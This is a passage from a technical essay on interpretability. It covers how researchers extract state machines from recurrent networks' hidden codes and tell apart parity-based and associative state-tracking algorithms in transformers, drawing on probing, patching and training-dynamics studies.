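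They treated two codes as the same if the average difference per unit was below 0.00001. To compare two layers, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 when each layer's code determines the other's.

The first-bit networks did seem able to discard more information about the input. The comparison between networks leaned slightly in the predicted direction, since the lowest amount of shared information in the final layers was a little higher for the networks with random labels. But the plots were noisy, especially for the random labels. The team took the results as evidence against their theory, but perhaps more against their experiment. Their overall similarity score averaged over all pairs of layers, so even a network compared with itself did not get the highest possible score.

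The tolerance was also so small that any two layers that kept all 32 strings apart would get a ratio of 1, whatever each layer had computed. The theory did not predict which strings a layer should group together, though such a prediction is easy to derive for the first-bit rule. A network that copies the bit can merge all 16 strings that begin with 0 from its first layer on, while a network that memorises has to keep many of them apart until it has looked up the answer.

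## Can a state machine be read off the clusters of a recurrent network?

Clusters are easier to interpret in a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Its hidden code after t symbols depends only on the code before and the new symbol, and its output depends only on the current code:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ).

So once two strings have exactly the same code, the network treats them alike whatever symbols follow.

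A finite automaton works the same way, but with a finite list of states instead of a continuous code. It has a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. The automaton for bit parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 moves it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. Reading 1011 takes it through odd, odd, even and odd, and the final state is correct because 1011 contains three ones.

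A network could also answer correctly by memorising every string, or by counting the ones and reporting whether the count is odd. The three procedures give the same answers on strings of up to ten bits, but they differ in which strings they merge into one state.

| Procedure | Do 011 and 110 share a state? | Do 1 and 111 share a state? | States for strings up to length 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
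| Memorise every string | no | no | 2,047 |
| Count the ones | yes | no | 11 |
| Flip between even and odd | yes | yes | 2 |

### From codes to states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extract an automaton from a recurrent network in five steps.

1. Run the network on a set of strings and record the code after each one. Each code is a provisional state, and the code before any input is the start state.
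2. Treat codes that are less than a small distance apart as the same state.
3. For each state and each symbol, apply the network's update once and note which state the new code belongs to.
4. Give each state the output that the network computes from its code.
5. Merge any states that no continuation can tell apart.

Hopcroft's algorithm, published in 1971, carries out the last step. It first groups the states by output. It then splits any group in which the same symbol takes some members to one group and the rest to another, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

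A network could count the ones in its input in a cycle of four, returning to 0 after 3. It outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. Reading a 1 takes any even state to an odd state and any odd state to an even one, while reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Neither group needs splitting, so the four states reduce to two.

The reduced machine is the smallest one with the same outputs, and each function has only one. Every network that computes parity correctly on all strings therefore reduces to the same two states, including the network that counts in fours. This means the reduced machine describes only the function. Any evidence about the algorithm is in how the unreduced machine groups strings into states.

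### Grammar nodes in three hidden units

In an early study of this kind, *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained an Elman network to predict the next letter in strings generated by a small grammar. The grammar was a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter, and following the arrows produced a string. Each of the five letters appeared at two places in the diagram, with different successors, so the current letter was not enough to predict the next one. The network had three hidden units and was trained on 60,000 strings.

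The network then classified 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of them grammatical, without a mistake. It also made correct predictions throughout grammatical strings of more than 100 letters. When Cleeremans and colleagues clustered the hidden codes, the codes grouped by node, whatever the current letter was. This is consistent with the network tracking its place in the diagram, much as an automaton would.

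But each cluster contained smaller clusters, grouped by the path the string had taken to the node. An automaton's state doesn't record how the machine reached it. A network can also use this extra detail. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, so the correct prediction depended on position as well as node. A network with 15 hidden units learned to use small differences between codes to tell, for example, that only V could follow TSSSXXV, while two letters could follow TSSXXV. Merging those codes into one state would have discarded information the network was using.

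They also found that a network with more hidden units than it needed could pass the same tests without having clusters that matched the nodes. The clusters matched the nodes only when units were scarce. So a lack of node clusters is poor evidence that a network isn't following the grammar, at least if we look only at distances between codes.

### Choosing how finely to cut

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted a state machine from the clusters of a recurrent network in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divided the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal parts, which split the space of hidden representations into q^N cells. They treated each cell the network visited as a state, followed the transitions between cells, and reduced the resulting machine.

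Since each q can give a different machine, they needed a way to choose among the machines. They extracted machines with several values of q, from networks of different sizes and starting weights, and preferred a small machine that kept reappearing. They tried this on a randomly generated grammar that they had not looked at. One network with ten hidden units gave a ten-state machine at q = 2, and one with six hidden units gave the same machine at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave machines that were all different and usually very large. The ten-state machine was exactly right for the grammar.

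The networks made errors, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made none. This is an excellent result for recovering the grammar, but it also means the machine can't be an exact description of the network, because it gives the right answer on strings that the network gets wrong.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed such errors on long strings to instability in the network's codes for the learned states. A code drifts slightly with each symbol and can eventually cross into the region of another state. The extracted machine doesn't drift, because each transition starts from a discrete state.

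### Merging a tree of prefixes

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, run a few hundred strings through the network and build a tree that memorises them, with one state for each prefix. The string ab, for example, gives states for the empty string, a and ab. They then merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the cosine similarity of the prefixes' hidden representations exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. Merging creates loops, which let the machine handle strings that were not in the tree.

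They tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of rules for strings of a's and b's. One of them accepts a string only if it has an even number of a's and an even number of b's, so its machine needs four states to track both parities. With 300 strings in the tree and κ = 0.01, the method recovered the correct machine in every run for six of the languages. For the remaining language, it recovered the correct machine in three of five runs and came close in the other two. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on those six languages but scored only 57% on the remaining one, roughly chance.

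The k-means version may have trouble partly because it sets transitions by majority vote. If most codes in cluster 1 move to cluster 2 on reading an "a", and a few move to cluster 3, the vote sends them all to cluster 2. But the split is a sign that cluster 1 isn't a single state.

The result also depends on the tolerance, κ. For the language that repeats ab, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. At κ = 0.4 the machine was nearly correct and nearly minimal. At κ = 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. A tolerance that is too strict is therefore less harmful than one that is too loose, because minimisation can remove redundant states but can't restore distinctions lost in merging.

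Merrill and Tsilivis also give a reason to expect real states in these networks. Their hidden units used tanh, so their outputs approach −1 or 1 as the weights grow. If all the units in a layer of 100 reached these limits, the layer would have a finite number of possible codes, and the network would be a finite automaton. Two such codes that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98, so a cut-off of 0.99 would separate them. Real codes fall short of the limits, but Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two codes with a high enough cosine still belong to the same state if both are close enough to their limiting values. With 100 units and κ = 0.01, each code must be within about 0.03 of its limiting value when codes are scaled to length 1. They didn't check this condition in their experiments, where a small κ followed by minimisation was enough.

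Growing weights might also explain why, for six of the languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to keep falling after their networks had reached 100% accuracy. The networks reached that accuracy within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For one language, they extracted a correct machine from far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after 2, with the same network accuracy. So training can change a network's internal states a good deal without changing its answers.

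### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argues that extraction finds automata in systems that are not automata. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and hidden representations that are close together now may not do so.

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that runs without input and outputs A or B according to the sign of its first unit. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the points were still together, but the ball had stretched. By the seventh step some were on the A side and some on the B side, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Dividing the state space into smaller cells only postpones the split. An extraction program would report a machine that can move from the same state to different next states, although the network is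 deterministic.

Kolen developed another part of the objection with Jordan Pollack, called the observers' paradox. In their example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. This gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. The sequences from wheels of many speeds form a language that needs a memory that can grow without limit, because the number of l's has to match the number of r's. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two moves the language to a still more complex class. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer.

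This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to a single network. One wheel produces at most three kinds of run with two regions and seven with three, and a finite automaton can handle either set. The jump in complexity appears only after pooling wheels of all speeds. Even for a single network, though, the machine depends on where the researcher draws the lines between regions, as the many unique machines in Giles and colleagues' experiment confirm.

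This matters to someone who claims that the network was implementing the automaton, though Kolen accepts that it doesn't matter to an engineer who wants the automaton and will throw the network away.

### Replies from noise and stability

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* notes that extracted automata very often behave correctly, and counters Kolen's criticism with Casey's (1996) *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*. If a network computes like a finite automaton and continues to do so when a little noise disturbs its codes, it must keep the codes for different states in separate regions, each with enough room to absorb the noise. Kolen's three-unit network does not meet the noise condition, because a disturbance of 0.01 changes its output a few steps later.

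Casey also claimed a converse, that networks with noisy codes can do no more than a finite automaton. Casey's *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* explains that the published proof was technically incorrect. But Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* also showed that arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata.

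Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* showed that networks with Gaussian noise can't even recognise every language that a finite automaton can. For example, they can't recognise the set of strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise always has some chance of producing a large jump, so the memory of the first symbol fades as the string gets longer. The same reasoning seems to rule out parity, since changing the first bit changes the answer no matter how many bits follow. If the noise is bounded and smaller than the gap between regions, the code never leaves its region and the memory can last.

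These theorems apply only to networks that tolerate noise, and a trained network may not. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn languages no finite automaton can process. Extracting a state machine from such a network can only give a finite approximation.

So a researcher has to check each network. One way is to take two codes from the same cluster, feed the network the same long continuation from each, and see whether the resulting codes keep sharing a cluster. Another is to vary the resolution, q. Giles and colleagues did this while training a network on a language that takes four states. Early in training, the size of the reduced machine depended on q. Once the network had learned the language, the reduced machine had four states for every q they plotted. A machine that stays the same across resolutions is unlikely to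 be a product of one observer's choices. But because the check uses the reduced machine, it mainly confirms which function the network computes.

### How a parity machine forms during training

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted automata throughout training to see where the states come from. Their network had a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units and learned to report the parity of the bits it had read so far. They trained it from small random weights on all strings of up to ten bits. They treated two codes as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the codes' standard deviation. The trained network was correct on far longer strings, tested up to length 10,000.

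At first, the extracted automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because small weights put all the codes close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network was in effect memorising. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. The error on longer strings then fell suddenly, at all lengths at once.

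The timing makes sense because, in a tree, a string longer than any in training leads to a code the network has never used. Once the transitions form a closed set, no string leads to a new code. If each state contains strings of only one parity, and each transition leads to a state of the correct parity, the answer stays correct for strings of any length.

Why training merges codes is less obvious, since the tree already fits the data. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to nearby codes producing nearby outputs. Suppose two strings need the same output and the network gets only one of them right. Moving the code of the string it gets wrong towards the code of the other also moves that string's output towards the right answer. Merging can therefore be the quickest way to reduce the error.

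To make this precise, they modelled two strings with nearby codes and the N continuations that follow both of them in the training data. They let gradient descent move the two codes freely, along with a smooth map from code to final output for each continuation, and approximated each map by a linear one near the two codes. The squared distance between the codes then settles at

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B), with A = d₀² − r s and B = r D.

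Here d₀ is the initial distance between the codes, and s is the average squared difference between their initial outputs, divided by d₀². D is the average squared difference between the two strings' target outputs. The factor r is N times the learning speed of the codes relative to that of the output maps.

The codes merge only if B is zero and A is negative. B is zero when the two strings should produce the same output after every continuation in the data. A is negative when the codes start close together and the outputs are sensitive to the difference between them. If B is zero but A is positive, the codes stop √A apart and remain separate states.

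With small starting weights, each update initially shrinks the distances between codes by some average factor G, which is below 1. The condition on A then becomes roughly

C < N G^(n−m),

where C is a constant that depends on the network, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. The model therefore predicts that merging needs enough data, small enough starting weights and long enough strings.

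The experimental results were consistent with all of this. All 103,460 pairs of codes that merged belonged to strings that agreed on all future outputs. Merging began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weight scale, they found a sharp boundary between networks that were correct on strings of length 100 and networks that performed at chance. All the networks had learned their training strings, so training error could not distinguish those that had formed a finite machine from those that had memorised.

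The simple model doesn't explain why the tree forms first, because two codes that agree can only move closer together in it. A more detailed version allows the two codes to change at different speeds during training, so one can move ahead of the other before they merge. Codes of longer strings should change faster, since the network applies the same weights more times to produce them. Pairs with a larger difference in length did move apart at first more often.

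Van Rossem and Saxe also checked whether codes merged only because the whole set was shrinking below a fixed threshold, and found that the average distance between codes never decreased. They found similar behaviour with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. The model leaves out noise, regularisation and any interaction among more than two codes, so it explains one way such a machine can form, and others may exist.

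### Redundant states and the number of clusters

The final automaton in the parity network had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine, so the extra states did not affect its answers. The merger condition predicts extra states, because pairs that include a short string often fail to merge. Many pairs of longer strings also failed to merge, perhaps because their codes never came close to each other during training.

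The redundancy may be extensive. The training strings form slightly more than a million pairs with the same parity. If the 103,460 merged pairs all came from one network's training strings, only about a tenth of the pairs that could have merged did.

The number of clusters is a poor guide to the algorithm. Two networks might have 15 and 40 clusters and both only switch between two states, even and odd. The count changes with the starting weights, the amount of data, the number of epochs and the researcher's threshold, none of which is part of the algorithm. The clusters' mutual information with parity doesn't identify the algorithm either, because a tree that memorises every input sequence and a two-state machine both score the full 1 bit.

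Reducing the machine goes too far the other way, since it would hide a count in cycles of four.

A more useful test is to check which strings share a state before reduction. If strings with one 1 and strings with three 1s share a state, the network isn't keeping a full count. If they have separate states, the network may be counting, or the states may be redundant copies of "odd". Because of the merger condition, the test should compare long strings, such as 1000000000 and 1110000000, since 1 and 111 might stay apart in any case. A researcher would also need to try several such pairs, and a count that wraps round at four would show up only in strings whose number of ones differs by four.

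### Merging in a transformer's attention

A transformer processes all positions in parallel rather than updating a single code symbol by symbol. Attention weights set how much each position draws on the others. Merging two codes therefore doesn't create a loop back to an earlier state, and there is no obvious automaton to extract.

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96. They counted distinct hidden codes and distinct attention patterns during training. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. The hidden codes showed no clear merging, so clustering them alone would have missed this change. In a similar run on modular addition, the number of hidden codes kept increasing.

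The attention result is less secure than the parity result. Van Rossem and Saxe set the threshold at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training, and report that with a much larger or smaller value they would have counted either one state or every possible state throughout. Kolen warned about this dependence on resolution, and here there is no extracted machine to run on new inputs as a check.

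## How can a parity strategy be told apart from others in a transformer?

A transformer builds its answer over a series of layers, not in a loop that could be turned into an automaton. If it computes parity first, parity should be available in earlier layers than the rest of the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for this and other signs in transformers that had learned to track shuffled objects.

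The network reads a list of rearrangements, such as "swap the first two", and outputs the current order of the objects after each one. Li and colleagues call the rearrangements actions and the current order the state. Three objects have six possible states, and five have 120. Barrington showed in 1986 that many other tasks, such as simulating a finite automaton, can be turned into tracking permutations of five objects.

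### Four ways to process a list of actions

Starting from ABC, a short list might run as follows.

| Action | Parity of the action | State afterwards | Parity of the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Swap the first two | odd | BAC | odd |
| 2. Swap the last two | odd | BCA | even |
| 3. Move the first to the end | even | CAB | even |
| 4. Swap the first two | odd | ACB | odd |

A sequential algorithm moves down this table one row per layer. Pythia-160M, the language model that Li and colleagues used most, has 12 layers, so it could process only about 12 actions this way.

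For three objects, there is a parallel algorithm, meaning one that finishes in a fixed number of layers however long the list is. It tracks the parity of the swaps and a count, modulo 3, of the rotations of all three objects, where each rotation counts forwards or backwards depending on the parity of the swaps before it. For five objects, theorists expect that the number of layers must grow with the length of the list.

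The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions before it knows where any object is. In the first layer, position 2 combines actions 1 and 2 into "move the first to the end", and position 4 combines actions 3 and 4 into "swap the first and last". In the second layer, position 4 combines these two results into "swap the last two", which turns ABC into ACB. In general, if h(t, l) is the rearrangement stored at position t after layer l, then

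h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by h(t, l − 1).

Each layer doubles the number of actions that a position covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. The intermediate results are rearrangements rather than states. For example, "swap the first and last" correctly summarizes actions 3 and 4 whatever order the letters were in before them.

The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd actions, which takes only a few layers because their order doesn't matter. Three of the four actions are odd, so the final state is also odd and must be ACB, BAC or CBA. The network then finds the rest of the answer, the parity complement, by combining neighbours as before. The complement could be the place of C. Actions 1 and 2 together move C from third place to second, and actions 3 and 4 together leave second place unchanged, so C ends up second. Only ACB and BCA have C second, and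 only ACB is odd, so the final state is ACB.

The second stage requires more information than where one letter goes. Suppose position 4 has stored only that actions 3 and 4 together send a letter in third place to the front. Both "swap the first and last" and "move the last to the front" do that, but they send a letter in second place to different places. To distinguish them, the network also needs to know that actions 3 and 4 together are odd. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove a general result about which summaries of neighbouring stretches can be combined without further information. For three objects, only the full rearrangement and its parity qualify. Li and colleagues deliberately left the combining step vague because different runs seemed to learn different and rather brittle versions of it.

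### Predictions for probes and patches

Li and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to read the state, and separately its parity, from the hidden representation at the last position. In an associative network, the state probe should succeed on lists of up to 2 actions after one layer, 4 after two, 8 after three, and so on. The parity probe may improve along with the state probe or fail at every layer, depending on how the network encodes a state. In a parity-associative network, the parity probe should succeed on lists of every length after a few layers, long before the state probe does.

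Their patching experiments started from pairs of lists that differed only in the first action and ended in different states. They ran the altered list, but at one layer they overwrote the codes of all positions from the first up to position t with the codes from the original list. They then measured how far the answer moved back towards the original one:

restored share = [D(patched) − D(altered)] / [D(original) − D(altered)],

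where D is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A share of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference.

In the four-action example, the effect of action 1 sits at position 1 before any layer has run, so restoring that position is enough. After one associative layer, the effect reaches the answer through position 2, and after two layers it is already in position 4. The stretch researchers must restore therefore doubles with each layer.

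| Algorithm | State probe | Parity probe | Stretch that patching must restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | one more action per layer | improves with the state, or fails | one position longer per layer |
| Parallel | all lengths after a fixed layer | all lengths after a fixed layer | one position, then the whole list |
| Associative | doubles per layer | improves with the state, or fails | doubles per layer |
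| Parity-associative | doubles per layer | all lengths after a few layers | depends on whether the two answers have the same parity |

The last entry gives the sharpest test. If the original and altered lists end in states of the same parity, the parity the network has already computed is correct for both, so only the complement needs repair. The stretch then doubles as it does in an associative network. If the parities differ, the early layers leave the wrong parity at the last position. Restoring an earlier stretch after that can repair the complement but not the parity, so the network should give an answer of the wrong parity.

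### Two families of trained networks

Li and colleagues generated a million different lists of 100 actions, for both three and five objects. They trained on 90% of the lists and kept the rest for analysis. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a Pythia-160M model, already trained on ordinary text, for 20 passes through the data. They also used GPT-2, other sizes of both models, and models with random starting weights. The training loss compared the network's predicted state with the correct one after each of the 100 actions.

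The trained networks fell into two families, one matching the associative predictions and the other matching the parity-associative predictions. Sometimes two networks that differed only in the order of their training data ended up in different families. Probing and patching always identified the same family for each network.

In the parity-associative networks, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct one of the six states a probability of about one third, as we would expect if the network had computed only the parity by then. Patching placed the parity computation a little later, at around layers 3 to 5. Same-parity pairs showed the doubling pattern in both families, but opposite-parity pairs showed it only in the associative networks. In the parity-associative networks, parity moved to the end of the list all at once, and patches after that point produced answers of the wrong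 parity.

Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one. A 12-layer model would not be expected to run the sequential algorithm on lists of 100 actions, but it could in principle have used the parallel one for three objects, so the absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative.

Attention patterns also differed between the two types of network. Li and colleagues scored each attention head (one of several units in a layer that determine which earlier positions to draw on) by the share of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. With three objects, the two highest scores in a parity-associative network were 90% and 86%, both in early layers, while the highest in an associative network was 3%. With five objects, the top scores were 84% and 6%, respectively. Picking out odd actions is a natural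 first step towards counting them, although the scores don't show how the network then works out whether the count is odd or even. In associative networks, attention formed a tree-like pattern that reached further back with each layer. The tree appeared only after Li and colleagues removed all but the strongest connections, and it still had redundant and crossing branches, so I would put more weight on the head scores.

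Li and colleagues call all of these signs "necessary, but not sufficient" for the corresponding algorithm, so the signs are much better for ruling out algorithms than for confirming the details of the one that remains. The doubling pattern, for example, shows how far information has travelled by each layer, but not how the network combines two stretches. A network that had memorised many combinations could produce the same pattern.

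### The prism and its pairs

In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the codes near the last layer form the triangular prism described earlier, with parity along one axis. In the plane perpendicular to that axis, the codes occupy three positions, each shared by one odd and one even state.

In every such network that Li and colleagues plotted, the representations formed a prism, but which states were paired varied from run to run. In one possible pairing, the two states of each pair have C in the same place. Li and colleagues suggest that a network with this pairing may have learned to build every rearrangement out of one particular swap and one rotation. I doubt that the pairing alone can support this, because any pairing of even states with odd ones would have a simple description. There are only six ways to match the three even states with the three odd ones, and each matches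 states either by where a particular letter is or by which letter is in a particular place.

With five objects, parity again had its own axis in one parity-associative Pythia-160M, and the codes formed four clusters according to the place of the first object, with two of the five places sharing a cluster. But three dimensions did not separate the 120 states, so most of the complement must lie in directions that the plot leaves out.

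### When an associative network also separates odd from even

Li and colleagues' main examples of associative networks did not encode parity linearly at any layer, but other associative networks did so at the final layer. One of these was a GPT-2 trained from scratch on three objects, and a plot of its representations shows odd and even states clearly separated.

Parity clusters are evidence for a parity strategy only if they appear at earlier layers than the state does. In a parity-associative network, parity is readable for long lists at layers where the state is still unreadable. In this GPT-2, parity became readable only once the network had computed the state. Someone who examined only a layer with parity clusters would miss this order and could easily conclude that the GPT-2 used a parity strategy.

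A network can name all six states correctly without having a linear code for their parity. A linear parity probe succeeds on the zigzag hexagon from the pairwise comparisons but fails if we flatten the hexagon into a plane, where a straight line can separate any one state from the other five but not the odd states from the even ones. The output layer can pick out the right state in both cases, so a parity probe on the final layer can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm.

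### Longer lists and the order of learning

The two families also differ in their mistakes, which researchers can study without inspecting the network's internals. Li and colleagues recorded the list length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for the state and its parity, while in parity-associative networks, parity stayed accurate on longer lists than the state did. The associative networks were generally more accurate on long lists.

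The two strategies also differ during training. Associative networks improved on state and parity together, while parity-associative networks first learned parity for the whole length of 100 and only then extended their accuracy on the state. This difference appeared early enough that Li and colleagues classified later networks by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probe and patching results.

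In a further experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on the first 10 actions of each list, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. After training on 25 actions, all five were perfect at that length, so a test at that length could not tell them apart. But the models that became associative could already handle 50 actions, while those that became parity-associative could not.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) offers a possible reason for learning parity first. Its theory separates the three-object task into a one-dimensional part, which is parity, and a two-dimensional part, in which the six rearrangements act as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The two parts would account for the prism's axis and plane. The theory predicts that training acquires the one-dimensional part first, with a delay that grows with the length of the list. Experimental results for lists of two to five actions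 were consistent with this prediction. But the learning rate and the size of the starting weights also changed between lengths, so length may not be the only cause of the growing delay. The tested lists were also much shorter than 100 actions.

### What shifts the choice

Which algorithm a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative families, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to become associative when pretrained and parity-associative when they started from random weights.

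Li and colleagues could also steer networks towards either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. When they trained a network to report only the parity of each list before training it on the full task, it learned the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative algorithm. Adding a loss term that rewarded a linear parity code in an early layer had the same effect.

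Networks first trained from scratch to predict the next symbol in artificial documents all became associative. The documents used the six rearrangements as words and had topics, so some words tended to occur together. In a control, training first on documents of random symbols didn't change the proportion of networks that learned each strategy. The effect therefore came from the structure of the earlier material, not from extra training alone.

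These experiments also give some support to the classification, because a preliminary parity task would be unlikely to produce the parity-associative signs so reliably if those signs had nothing to do with computing parity.

### Repeating the experiment

Zhang and Li (a different Li) repeated the three-object training setup with Pythia-160M, generating fresh lists instead of reusing a fixed set of one million. Of four networks, three became associative and one learned parity first. Three of the four started from random weights, and two of those became associative, contrary to the tendency Li and colleagues reported for Pythia. With only three networks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

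They then varied the depth of the same architecture, training eight networks from scratch at each of four depths for 10,000 steps.

| Layers | Median position at which state accuracy fell below 98% | Networks that learned parity, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 15 | 7 |
| 12 | 39 | 7 |

Adding layers helped a great deal with the state but had no clear effect on whether the network learned parity. This fits the idea that parity needs only a few layers, while the rest of the answer needs more layers for longer lists.

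Zhang and Li trained smaller transformers on the five-object task, with 4, 8 or 12 layers and 36 combinations of starting weights and data order. The networks either learned parity first or made no progress, and none became associative. Zhang and Li also ran Li and colleagues' released five-object code once, in low-precision arithmetic, but that run stayed at chance and they left it out of their analysis. These results suggest that the balance between the two families depends heavily on the model and how it is trained. They do not refute the original five-object result, which came from a larger model that had usually been pretrained on text.

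### Parity as the part that ignores order

In Zhang and Li's main experiments, many transformers learned to track parity but not the exact state. On three objects, four-layer networks got the parity right 99.9% of the time over positions 17 to 100. When the parity was right, they predicted the correct state about 33.3% of the time, as if guessing among the three states with that parity. On five objects, where 60 states share each parity, they did so about 1.7% of the time, or one in 60. After five million training updates, one network on four objects still tracked only parity beyond the first nine actions.

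Zhang and Li prove that if a network has only the count of each action, and not their order, it can always compute the parity of the result from lists of three or more permutations, but nothing finer. This suggests testing for a parity strategy by shuffling the earlier actions and checking whether the predictions change. In 28 of their transformers, trained on seven sets of actions, shuffling changed the output probabilities by an average of at most 0.016 bits beyond the positions that the networks tracked exactly. An associative network should be much more sensitive to shuffling, because its state depends on the order.

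The theorem also identifies strategies that resemble parity but use a different grouping. If all the actions are even permutations of four objects, parity never changes, so it can't distinguish between states. Zhang and Li's transformers still learned a grouping that doesn't depend on the order of the actions. It divides the states into three sets of four, and one network predicted the right set 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a subgroup divides a larger group, as are the sets of odd and even permutations. A researcher who tested only for parity would miss this strategy, although it works in the same way.

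Zhang and Li's probe results need the same caution as the associative networks without a linear parity code, because a linear probe can miss a quantity that a network has learned. In one network, a linear probe predicted such a quantity with only 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, although that quantity was the product of two others that probes could read.

Recurrent networks learned differently. Three recurrent networks trained on five objects first learned parity, then parity together with the place of one object, then parity together with the places of two. Two of them went on to track the full state almost perfectly. A fourth, of a slightly different design, reached full tracking through a series of groupings with no parity stage that Zhang and Li could detect. The place of an object is convenient to store for a network that reads one action at a time, because the current place and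 the next action determine the new place. A transformer that combines stretches of the list can't use it so easily, for the reason given above. Zhang and Li found no grouping by an object's place in standard transformers, but they found one when they fed a transformer's later layers back into its earlier ones. They present the difference as an observation about their networks and don't claim that it limits what transformers can do.

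### Beyond lists with every state labelled

Li and colleagues gave all their networks the correct state after every action during training, which is unusually frequent feedback. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested less frequent feedback. As the gap between revealed states grew from one step to four, transformers rapidly lost the ability to track permutations, and when the actions could be any permutation instead of only swaps, they did not learn the task. The two families may therefore appear only in networks that receive frequent corrections.

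Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* and report that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel at the last word, without updating a state step by step. This agrees with Li and colleagues on the absence of sequential tracking. But a model could do well on sentences about moving objects between boxes with neither algorithm, because they often require only the last few facts about one box, while the order of shuffled objects can depend on every action.

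## What does a strategy based on order or counting look like in the hidden codes?

The transformers that tracked shuffled objects either computed parity early or obtained it together with the full state. A network that reads a string of bits, as the recurrent networks did, could also find parity by counting the ones. A network that counts should have one cluster for each possible count, perhaps laid out in order, instead of two clusters for odd and even.

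### Units that count

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained small networks on the parity of strings of two to eight bits. The task is hard because the most similar strings, those that differ in a single bit, always need different answers. The networks had no direct connections from input to output, so all the information had to pass through one hidden layer. Such a network needs at least one hidden unit per bit.

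The solution that training found works like a row of switches with rising thresholds. With four bits, the first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output unit then adds the hidden units with weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1. If three inputs are on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if all four are on, it is 0. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before they saw it in a trained network. (The small XOR network described earlier, with one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", is the two-bit version.)

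The five possible hidden codes are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. The distance between two codes is the square root of the difference in their counts, so neighbouring counts are 1 apart and the two extremes are 2 apart. The clusters are therefore in order of count, and strings of opposite parity can be closer than strings of the same parity.

One four-bit network reached its solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen strings. The number of active hidden units equaled the number of zeros in the string, not the number of ones. This doesn't change the clusters, because strings with the same number of zeros also have the same number of ones. Which hidden units came on depended only on that number, not on which inputs were on.

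The ordered clusters are good evidence of counting here. The network was trained on all sixteen strings, so it could have answered correctly by memorising them. But the hidden layer grouped strings that have nothing in common except their count, and the network computes its answer from that layer with just one weighted sum.

Other networks trained on the same task may not count so neatly. In cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, an online reproduction, the activations of two of the four hidden units in the main run rose or fell steadily with the number of ones. The other two peaked at intermediate counts, and one of these activated strongly for only some of the strings with one or three ones. Strings with the same count could therefore have different codes. This is weak evidence, because the reproduction has no named author and uses a different input encoding. However, its starting weights were chosen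 to favour counting, which makes the departures from counting more notable.

### Four random bits

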